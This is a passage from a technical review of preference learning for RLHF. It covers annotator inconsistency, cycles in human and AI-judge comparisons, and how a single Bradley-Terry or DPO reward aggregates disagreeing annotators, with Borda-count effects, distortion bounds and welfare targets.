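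The PRISM figure is fragile. In a robustness check that applied the same similarity threshold and covered 43,933 pairs, the rate was 55%. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts and answers. The others differed in some way, usually in the answer, so a different score may have been reasonable.

Also requiring the same model left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can look balanced or evasive. The researchers selected for inconsistency, so these cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are.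 The scale is also a problem because someone may be sure that a greeting is fine without knowing whether "fine" means 50 or 100. This uncertainty would not matter in a choice between a good greeting and a bad one.

PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts, and each pair made roughly the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for these prompts, 17% differed by more than 30 points. In one pair, both prompts asked for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor, and one person gave the maximum harm score to one and zero to the other.

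They claim that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. They used only themes in which the person had rated at least five prompts, and split the annotators at the median.

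On average, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that much. The flipped labels come from simulated panels of five annotators, with 50 points as the cut-off between harmful and harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, labels flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

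It's also unclear whether the measure captures inconsistency. An annotator who distinguishes mild from severe prompts within a theme will show more variance than one who rates the whole theme as extremely harmful. The second annotator will look more consistent and have a higher average rating, which could explain part of the 13.2-point gap. Removing "inconsistent" annotators might therefore remove some of the most careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

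### The 66% ceiling

Trying to predict people's choices is another way to gauge how idiosyncratic they are. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, did this with data from 23,707 people in the UK and US who each talked to two anonymous models and compared them. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, predictors based on length, structure, flattery, AI-judged quality and other features of the conversations picked the winner about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

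Several attempts to improve the predictions failed. Tuning changed the result by less than half a point. An AI judge that read both conversations changed it by about one point, even when it also saw the person's past reasoning. Dividing people into hidden classes with different preferences did not help. A language model studied the choices and proposed features, but using them made the predictions 1.4 points worse. Most of the wrong predictions were on close pairs.

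Prolific notes that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's ratings, close to the predictors' 66% accuracy. The match is probably a coincidence, though Prolific suspects otherwise, because the share of variance explained does not limit how accurate predictions can be. How often people contradict themselves is a better guide to that limit. If they err 20% of the time, as in the small retest above, even a perfect model of their true preferences would be right only 80% of the time. The 14-point gap between 66% and 80% would then come from tastes or qualities that the predictors missed. This estimate is very rough because it combines two different tasks, and Prolific has not yet run its own retest.

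If tastes differ a lot, a person's past choices should help predict their next one. In this dataset they did not, but the data were too sparse to reveal much about a person's taste, with only about two decisive votes per person and only 2,386 people who had made five or more comparisons.

Prolific found lasting differences in how people choose a winner. Some tend to prefer their overall winner on every dimension, while others pick a winner despite preferring its rival on a dimension such as trust. People repeated their pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of these differences, so a reward model that groups annotators by demographics would miss nearly all of them. Small average differences between countries can still move a model several places in a ranking.

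### Taste, different readings or no preference

Suppose two annotators disagree about whether the short or the long answer to the wine-stain question is better. They may want different things, or they may want the same thing but interpret "helpful" differently, one as quick to use and the other as thorough. Or one of them may not care and may have clicked at random. All three explanations can produce the same binary labels.

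If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, more labels will not remove the misspecification bias of a single reward. Developers need to keep annotator identities and either model the different preferences or decide openly whose should count. Taking the majority label discards the minority's preferences and hides the decision to do so. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, standard reward models favored one response almost as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

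If annotators read the task differently, the remedy is better instructions, or separate questions about accuracy, length and tone. A richer choice model could do harm, because it would find stable groups of annotators and fit them well but represent a misunderstanding as a difference in values. Consistency checks cannot catch such misunderstandings either, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time.

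*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such differences in safety labels. The researchers fit a simple model to each annotator's labels, using concepts in the text such as a mention of ammunition, and compare which concepts lead each person to call a text unsafe. This can show that two annotators apply different rules, but not always why. They concede that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) draws on psychological research to make a similar distinction between people who define the problem differently and people who weigh the same evidence differently.

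If an annotator has no preference between two responses, the label is random and the correct reward gap is zero. With only one label per pair, a flexible reward model may memorise the random label, and a model with several annotator types may fit a spurious type to it. A tie option and repeated labels would help more than either kind of model. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such non-attitudes, but they accept that an annotator who picks response A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

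The audits do not show how much each explanation contributes. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that taste matters, since the answers that divide annotators often differ in length and format, but their data cannot rule out that random choices cause many of the splits. Ghafouri and colleagues base their case for absent preferences mainly on scores for single items, which may be less stable than choices between two answers.

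Binary labels alone cannot show whether annotators disagree because they choose at random, have different tastes or interpret the task differently. If annotators judge some pairs twice, random choices will show up as reversals, while choices based on taste or a fixed interpretation will mostly stay the same. Giving some annotators clearer instructions would then show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from different interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds about $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

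## Cycles in human and AI comparisons of model answers

A single reward cannot fit a cycle among answers to the same prompt, but researchers have mostly looked for cycles in leaderboards and in the choices of AI judges, which often replace human annotators. On a leaderboard, people vote on pairs of models and each vote can concern a different prompt, so the models can form a cycle even if the answers to every prompt have a clear order. An AI judge may choose in cycles where people don't. The rate of cycles found in one setting therefore does not apply to another.

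### Separating cycles from errors

A single mistaken label can turn a ranking into a cycle. Suppose an annotator ranks A above B above C but picks the wrong answer in each pair with probability e. The three choices form a cycle if only the label for A and C is wrong, or if only that label is right:

P(cycle) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

At an error rate of 20%, as in the small retest described earlier, 16% of triads (sets of three answers) would be cyclic even if the annotator had no cyclic preferences. Collecting several labels per pair helps distinguish cycles caused by errors from real ones. If errors are independent, taking the majority label reduces the share of triads with false cycles to 9% with three labels per pair and 5% with five, while real cycles become clearer.

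Kendall and Smith published the standard way of counting cycles in 1940. It requires a label for every pair among n answers. A triad without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two, so an answer with a wins comes top in a(a − 1)/2 such triads. Subtracting these from the total leaves the cycles:

cyclic triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a(a − 1)/2

If an annotator compares every pair of four answers and the answers win 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, two of the four triads are cyclic. Random choice would make a quarter of triads cyclic on average. A count well below that shows that the annotator was not choosing at random, but it doesn't show whether the remaining cycles are errors.

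Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, use the size of each preference as well as its direction. Their tests are for graded comparisons, such as "A is better by two points", although they also discuss binary choices. They fit one score μ to each item and add up the squared misfit:

R = Σ n_ij (ȳ_ij − (μ_i − μ_j))²

Here n_ij is the number of comparisons between items i and j, and ȳ_ij is the average margin by which i wins. If R is larger than chance would explain, no set of scores fits the data. In simulations, these tests detected poor fit much more often than tests based on the Kendall-Smith count.

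Their theory also shows why labeling each pair only once is a problem. With many items and m comparisons of each pair, the average squared misfit approaches ψ² + σ²/m, where ψ² is the cyclic part of the preferences and σ² is the variance of a single comparison. Repeated comparisons of the same pair provide an estimate of σ², but without them the two terms are hard to separate. If the compared pairs contain no closed loop, R is always zero, so a dataset with two answers per prompt cannot reveal any cycles among answers.

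Scores can fit the comparisons poorly even when there is no cycle. If A beats B by two points, B beats C by two and A beats C by one, no scores fit these margins exactly, but A is still the best answer and C the worst.

Most tests assume transitivity unless the data contradict it, so a dataset may pass only because it has too few labels. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere and tests whether the data rule this out. For each triad, the test finds the best-fitting choice rates that violate transitivity or lie on the boundary, where a rate is exactly 50%. It then measures how much worse these rates fit than the observed ones, as twice the drop in log-likelihood. To conclude at the 5% level that transitivity holds, the smallest of these values across all triads must exceed about 4.23,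 no matter how many items there are.

Suppose 100 labels per pair favour A over B, B over C and A over C by 60 to 40 each. These preferences look transitive, but lowering the rate for A over C to 50% gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of only 4.03, which is too small for the test to confirm transitivity. Confirming it would take about 105 labels per pair at these rates, or about 11 if every split were 80 to 20. Toyoda evaluated the test on simulated data with 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair. The test requires the same number of comparisons for each pair, so it can't be used on most preference datasets.

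### Human judgments

There is very little evidence on how often people choose in cycles among answers to one prompt. Many datasets can't contain such cycles because of how their developers obtained the labels. Pairs derived from a ranking, or from a separate score for each answer, are always transitive. So are most of the 1.3 million human comparisons in *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, because they come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred comment is the one with more votes despite being posted later. If A has more votes than B and B has more than C, C cannot have more than A.

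MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions with answers from six models each, is a more promising dataset in which to look for cycles. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) use 1,689 human judgments of the first-turn answers in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. There are 15 possible pairs per question, or 1,200 in total, so complete triads should be common. But with so few judgments per pair, many of the cycles would be errors, and others could come from combining different people's choices.

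There is more evidence on cycles among whole models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined human votes in seven datasets, five from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and two from the research group TIGER-Lab. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in all seven and weak stochastic transitivity in four. In the vision data, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yet every dataset had one model that beat all the others (Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp in the vision data), so cycles affected the lower places more than the top one.

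These violations are less convincing than they seem because Gharat and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain them. In one of the text-to-image datasets, the winning vote shares in the cycle are 52%, 52% and 51%. Distinguishing 52% from an even split at the 5% significance level takes about 2,400 votes, and distinguishing 51% takes about 9,600. In three of the datasets, a pair needed only one vote to qualify.

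Strong stochastic transitivity is even easier to violate by accident. If two models are equally good, a third model should beat both at the same rate. The recorded rates will differ by chance, and about half the time the difference will count as a violation.

Even a well-established cycle among models doesn't imply a cycle among answers. Suppose everybody agrees that model X is best at coding, followed by Y and then Z. For writing the order is Y, Z, X, and for factual questions it is Z, X, Y. If the three types of prompt are equally common, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X overall, as in Condorcet's example but with types of prompt instead of groups of people. A single ranking of the models would be misleading, but a reward model could fit all of these choices because it scores answers to one prompt at a time.

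### AI judges

AI judges are easier to study because researchers can ask them about every pair of answers. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers, and Tripathi and colleagues tested two on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers to varied prompts. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how many prompts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, had at least one cycle among four answers.

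| Study | AI judge | Unit | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Testable triads of long answers | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Testable triads of long answers | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Testable triads of long answers | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback samples | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback samples | 10.8% |
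| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Prompts with four answers | 5.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompts with four answers | 8.2% |

The rates are not comparable across studies. Four answers contain four triads, and without ties, a set with any cycle has one or two cyclic triads. GPT-5.2's cycles on 5.0% of prompts therefore correspond to 1.3% to 2.5% of triads. Jahan and colleagues call a triad untestable if the answer shared by the first two comparisons wins both, and they seem to exclude such triads. If so, their rates over all triads would be about a third lower, or roughly 3%, 8% and 11%. All of these judges are older models, and current ones may be more consistent.

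The order of the answers can create cycles even when a judge has no preference among them. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it sees the pairs as A-B, B-C and C-A, because it will choose A, then B, then C. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order in a separate test, agreement with human labels changed by 0.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three judges rank in the same order on cycles, but three are too few to establish a link. These changes also understate the effect of order, because new errors and new correct choices cancel out. Order can't explain all cycles, since Tripathi and colleagues varied it and still found them.

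Pressure to pick a winner may also contribute to cycles. Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well. The judges could declare a tie, but did so for only 2% to 7% of pairs. When they scored each answer separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs. A judge that picks at random between equally good answers will produce some cycles. If it consistently picks the answer with the more confident tone, it will produce no cycles, but training on its labels will reward that tone.

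Scoring each answer separately, instead of comparing answers in pairs, prevents cycles but can miss small differences. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o was more accurate when comparing two answers directly, but smaller judge models often did better with separate scores.

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. For example, one that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. In the tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o had less than a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's cycle rate but agreed with human labels only slightly more often (69% versus 68%).

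Third options affect AI judges too. Tripathi and colleagues had the two Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one of them. When the replaced answer came last in the prompt, the other two switched order in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When it came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. These reversals look like violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but some may be random. A fair test would also measure how often the order changes when the judge sees the same three answers twice.

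Developers often ask a judge to reason before it gives a verdict, which Wang and colleagues found makes the judge look more certain. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict. On pairs from the original RewardBench, GPT-4o's verdicts had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second figure measures the spread after one particular piece of reasoning, so generating new reasoning for each verdict might restore some of the spread. If a developer samples many verdicts after the same reasoning, the labels will look nearly unanimous, which makes saturation more likely.

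Reasoning also made severe order bias more common. Its net effect on cycles is hard to predict, because it should prevent some cycles by reducing random variation but could add others by strengthening order bias.

Developers usually correct for order bias by asking the judge about each pair in both orders, but the outcome depends on how they combine the two judgments. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first. Counting each judgment as one vote gives a tie, whereas averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. With Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, averaging before picking a winner raised accuracy from 57% to 73%.

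### Testing whether noise explains the violations

If cycles came only from random errors, more labels would remove them. *Voting with the Graph* assumes that cycles do come only from random errors, and uses them to find labels that are probably wrong. Results from Jahan and colleagues cast some doubt on this assumption. They ran their judges at temperature zero, which makes a model nearly deterministic, and used the majority of three verdicts, so random variation should have caused few of their cycles.

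Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption directly. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

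They then measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time, so a rate of 55% is a shortfall of 15 points. Some shortfall will occur by chance even if a model has a single ranking. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two scores into a choice rate. They required only that a larger gap never lower the favourite's chance of winning, so they did not have to assume Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted curve and compared their average shortfall with that of the real data.

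The real shortfall was significantly larger in all 28 combinations of model and task, even within a single prompt version and order. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

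The violations were also concentrated on particular items. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared cities, 13.8% of the triads that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. Inconsistent beliefs about one city would explain this better than equal noise in every comparison. Chawla and colleagues themselves propose that a model switches between several rankings.

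Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" narrowly, for models in which every item has independent noise of the same kind. Their result therefore counts against Bradley-Terry, but not against Thurstonian models with unequal or correlated noise, or mixtures of rankings. The average win rate also only approximates an item's underlying score, so an excess as small as 0.02 points may mean little. Many of the violations are not cycles, as in the example above, where A still beats C 55% of the time.

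For training on AI labels, this suggests that asking the same judge more often will measure its choice rates more precisely but won't make them fit a single reward. The remaining error would be misspecification bias. The size of this bias for model answers is still uncertain, because the closest thing to them in these experiments is jokes. Researchers could measure it by sampling 50 answers to a prompt and having an AI judge compare every pair many times, which would be impractical with people.

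## What one Bradley-Terry reward learns from annotators who disagree

To see how much misspecification bias heterogeneity alone can cause, suppose that labels are unlimited and each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with a personal reward, or utility, for each answer. No annotator has cyclic preferences, and context has no effect. The developers pool the labels without recording who gave them, then fit a single reward.

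### Two groups and one pair

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show with a simple example that the fitted reward can have the wrong sign. Suppose 70% of annotators have a utility of +1 for an answer, 30% have −3, and everyone has 0 for the alternative. The majority choose the answer with probability σ(1), or 73%, and the minority with probability σ(−3), or 5%. The pooled choice rate is

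0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.526

A Bradley-Terry model fits a 52.6% preference rate with a reward of log(0.526/0.474), or about +0.10. But the mean utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the reward model favours an answer that leaves annotators worse off on average.

The fitted reward has the wrong sign because the logistic function flattens at extreme values. Moving the minority's utility from 0 to −3 lowers their choice rate by 45 percentage points, but moving it from −3 to −30 can lower it by at most five more. At −30, the mean utility would be −8.3, but the fitted reward would still be about +0.05.

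The effect of a reward as small as +0.10 depends on the weight of the KL penalty. With a weight of 1, training raises the odds of the answer against the alternative by 11%. With a weight of 0.1, it multiplies those odds by 2.8, whereas training on mean utility would have divided them by about 7.

### From the closest fit to the Borda count

A single reward can always match the pooled rate for one pair. With three or more answers it usually can't, because a mixture of different Bradley-Terry models is not itself a Bradley-Terry model. As Pukdee and colleagues proved, training then finds the closest approximation in KL divergence. The reason is short. If annotators choose A over B at rate p and the reward implies a rate of q, the expected loss per label is

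−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is the loss of a perfect prediction. It doesn't depend on the reward, so training can only reduce the KL terms. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) wrote the objective in the same form and warned that it could go wrong when annotators have diverse viewpoints.

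To find the best reward for an answer y, set the derivative of the loss to zero. If D(z) is the probability of sampling answer z for a comparison, this gives

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is the average rate at which y beats the sampled alternatives, known as its Borda count after the voting rule. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher average win rate always means a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces the equation back to Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF with annotators who disagree.

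*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red > green > blue, and three rank blue > red > green. Each colour takes part in ten comparisons, of which red wins seven, blue six and green two. The reward therefore ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

The proof assumes that developers draw both answers in a pair independently from the same distribution and that each answer has its own free reward. Real reward models violate the second assumption because they share parameters between answers, which can make the ranking worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) about rewards that are linear in fixed features of the answer. Unlike the Borda count, such a reward can rank A below B even if every annotator prefers A, because the fit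 to other pairs outweighs the fit to this one.

### The ranking depends on the sampled answers

In the colour example, red ranks first because of its comparisons with green. Blue beats red by three to two, but all five annotators prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. If developers sample red and blue equally often, red ranks first when green makes up more than a fifth of the samples. Below that share, blue ranks first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

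The same happens with DPO. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO raises the probability of answers, relative to the reference model, in the order of their Borda counts. In one of their examples, two equally large groups have these utilities:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
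| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the third answer makes up 2% of the samples and the other two are equally common, DPO favours the second answer, which also has the highest mean. At 4%, it favours the first. The calculation already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not help.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew surveys of public opinion to test how often a change in how options are sampled could change the Borda ranking. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from each group's answers, then searched for a sampling scheme that would change the ranking. They found one for 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed for 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These figures count the rankings that at least one sampling scheme could change, so a typical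 scheme may change fewer. They also don't account for disagreement within each political group.

Nobody designs the mix of answers in a preference dataset, so a model may give one answer in ten different wordings and a rival answer only once. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted reward then depends partly on the number of paraphrases. This dependence looks like a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), although no annotator is influenced by a third option. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones in the dataset, but developers still have to decide which answers count as similar.

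The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average". Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but DPO favours medium ones.

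However, annotators in this example choose medium summaries over either alternative only 50.3% of the time, so the fitted reward gap is about 0.01. A policy would end up writing mostly medium summaries only if it trained with a very weak KL penalty. The larger error is that all three lengths get almost the same reward, even though their mean utilities differ by a third of a point.

### Strong preferences count for less

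Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its percentile rank among the sampled answers, averaged across annotators. It measures how many alternatives annotators rank below the answer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

One example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The information is a minor nuisance to them but could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. Mean utility is higher when the assistant includes the information, but the fitted reward is higher when the assistant leaves it out.

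Aouad and colleagues derive the weighting exactly for a special case. Let X be the difference between the features of two answers, and let an annotator's utility gap be θ·X, where the vector θ describes what this person values. If X is normally distributed with mean zero, the fitted reward vector points in the direction of

E[w(θ) θ], where w(θ) = E[p(1 − p)] and p = σ(θ·X)

Here p is the annotator's probability of choosing the first answer, so p(1 − p) is the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 for an annotator who is equally likely to choose either answer and about 0.05 for one who is 95% sure. The formula follows from Stein's lemma, an identity for normal variables. Apart from a matrix that cancels, the lemma turns the average of σ(θ·X)X into θ times the average of the logistic function's slope, p(1 − p).

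Annotators with strong preferences therefore get the lowest weight, but if the features are normally distributed, their influence levels off instead of vanishing. When θ is large, the weight falls in proportion to 1/‖θ‖, while the vector it multiplies grows in proportion to ‖θ‖. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far, for such features, in concluding that annotators with the strongest preferences drop out entirely. An annotator whose utility gaps have a standard deviation of 3 has about 1.7 times as much influence on the fitted reward as one whose gaps have a standard deviation of 1, whereas the mean would give them three times as much. However strong their preferences, an annotator can never have more than about 1.9 times the influence of the one with a standard deviation of 1.

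Annotators can disagree without distorting the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward ranks answers by mean utility if annotators' deviations from the mean are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. These assumptions might roughly hold for small differences in taste, but they are unlikely to hold when some answers are much more divisive than others, such as a blunt opinion on abortion next to a neutral overview.

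Aouad and colleagues also measured the distortion in a simulation. They used survey responses from 200 real people and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each person would be to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and averaged the results. A standard reward trained on sampled choices ranked about 12% of pairs differently from this average, and their own method, the sign estimator, reduced this to about 8%. When they increased the variance between people twelvefold, the standard reward's error rose to 18%. Some of the 12% may be ordinary estimation error, because the reward had 2,880 fitted coefficients. GPT-4o-mini may also exaggerate or understate how much real people differ.

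### What anonymous pairs cannot reveal

No method can recover mean utility from anonymous pairs in general. The 52.6% choice rate in the two-group example would also arise if every annotator had a utility of +0.10. Mean utility is negative in the two-group population and positive in the uniform one, but their labels look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result for annotators who always choose what they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice.

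The obstacle is again that the logistic function is curved. If choice rates rose linearly with utility gaps, the average choice rate would determine the average gap. Numerical ratings would avoid the problem in theory, since a least-squares fit to each annotator's true utilities converges to the mean. But as the PRISM scores showed, one person's ratings of the same reply can vary widely.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility a method can lose because of this lack of information. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited labels, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and an annotator picks A over B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where k determines how reliably people choose what they prefer. At k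 = 5, someone with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B picks A 99% of the time.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, given one label per annotator | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Standard RLHF and DPO | Between about k and k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k |

The approximations hold for large k. Nash learning trains a policy to win comparisons against rival policies, without fitting a reward. At k = 5, Nash learning has a distortion of 2.5, while the upper bound on distortion for standard RLHF without a KL limit is 6.4.

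The k/2 limit comes from a population in which a small minority have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for the rest. Everyone else has a tiny utility for each of the other answers and 0 for the special one. With the right group sizes, the labels for every pair split 50:50, so they don't distinguish the special answer from the others even though it has by far the highest mean utility.

The exponential result involves three answers. Most annotators love C, mildly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority care only about B. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. The majority choose C almost every time, so the minority's votes can give B a slightly higher win rate than A. The reward then ranks B above A. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, so it moves to B instead of A, although A has a much higher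 mean utility.

This can happen only if the compared answers differ greatly from those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two sets of answers match. A developer who trains on a public dataset of other models' answers is closer to the worst case than one who collects labels on the model's own answers. Theorists constructed these worst cases, and nobody has measured the distortion in a real preference dataset.

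Knowing who gave which label makes it possible to recover the annotators' mean utility, but DPO can use little of that information. Suppose one annotator of each type labels every pair. When they all agree, the odds that they prefer A rather than B equal the exponential of the sum of their utility gaps, so DPO can learn the mean utility from these pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss of this kind can also use the pairs on which annotators disagree and still converge to the right policy.

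They tested the idea by simulating three types of annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the labels. A standard reward model agreed with the mean utility on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained only on unanimous labels. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. So heterogeneity lowered agreement by about four percentage points for both methods in this simulation, while DPO had a much larger error from other causes.

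### The majority defence

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it breaks basic rules of voting. Two of these rules are Condorcet consistency, which requires an answer to rank first if a majority prefers it to each of the others, and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to rank all answers as the majorities do whenever the majority preferences form a ranking. The reward in the colour example breaks both rules, because the majorities rank blue > red > green and the reward ranks red first.

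Xiao and colleagues argue that most datasets have at most one label per pair, so every observed choice rate is 0% or 100%. If annotators compare every pair once, an answer's Borda count is its number of wins, so an answer that beats all the others comes first. They prove that standard training satisfies both rules under this condition, even if the labels contain cycles elsewhere.

The proof is correct, but we can infer little from it about what the annotators as a group prefer, because the "majority" for each pair is a single person. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to each of three other answers. If a different annotator labels each pair, A wins all three comparisons only 22% of the time (0.6³). In the other 78% of cases, the theorem does not guarantee that A comes first. When A does win all three, its best-fitting reward is infinite (saturation). If a prompt has only two answers, as in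 many datasets, both rules only require the chosen answer to get a higher reward than the rejected one.

The argument also assumes a separate reward for each answer, but a neural network learns from many similar pairs at once. If 60% of annotators prefer the shorter answer across thousands of similar prompts, the network will learn something close to the 60% rate, even though each pair has only one label. It therefore averages over annotators, and the Borda result applies approximately. So the defence works best for a reward model that memorises individual labels, which developers try to prevent.

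For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training on the majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already do this. The reward then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, which is the Copeland rule, and blue comes first in the colour example. But majority labels discard even more information about the strength of preferences. In the two-group example, a 53% majority would become a unanimous label for the answer with negative mean utility. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that standard RLHF fails a criterion of fairness between groups.

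### Whether average utility is the right target

Most of these criticisms assume that a model should maximise mean utility. The usual justification is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose individuals and society both have consistent preferences over gambles, and society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues rely on this argument but concede that their utilities concern definite outcomes, not gambles.

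Shirali and colleagues argue instead from the fact that choices reveal a person's utilities only up to an added constant. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities ranks the options the same way whatever the constants are. Choice data alone therefore can't determine which option maximises the utility of the worst-off group, for example, though a target that requires other data may still be fair.

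Averages also don't reflect how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The means are equal, but many people would prefer the first answer because nobody does badly. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is also higher for the first answer (2 × 2 against 3 × 1).

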